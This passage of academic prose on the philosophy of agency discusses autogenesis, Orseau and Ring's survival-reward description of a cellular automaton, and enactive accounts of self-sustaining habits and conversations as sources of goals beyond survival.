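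Such a unit would have a standard of success that no designer gave it, because it can fail to persist. An observer could still describe it with a reward of 1 for each step it survives, as Orseau and Ring did with the heart of their cellular automaton. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this description fits because of how the unit works, whereas a designer could swap the kitchen robot's reward for its opposite. They admit that they have not shown how autogenesis could start an evolutionary process in a brain, and that this kind of minimal agency is not enough to explain human agency.

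Human goals extend far beyond survival. A cook may want tomatoes spread evenly over a platter even though survival does not depend on it, and parents sometimes give up their lives for their children. Enactive theorists reply that habits and social interactions can sustain themselves too. Thompson describes conversations and dances in which the interaction takes on a form of autonomy and meaning emerges between the people involved. This fits Suchman's observation that people may discover their intentions in conversation. But an argument that neither person wants can also keep itself going, so an interaction can sustain itself without anyone having the goal of continuing it.
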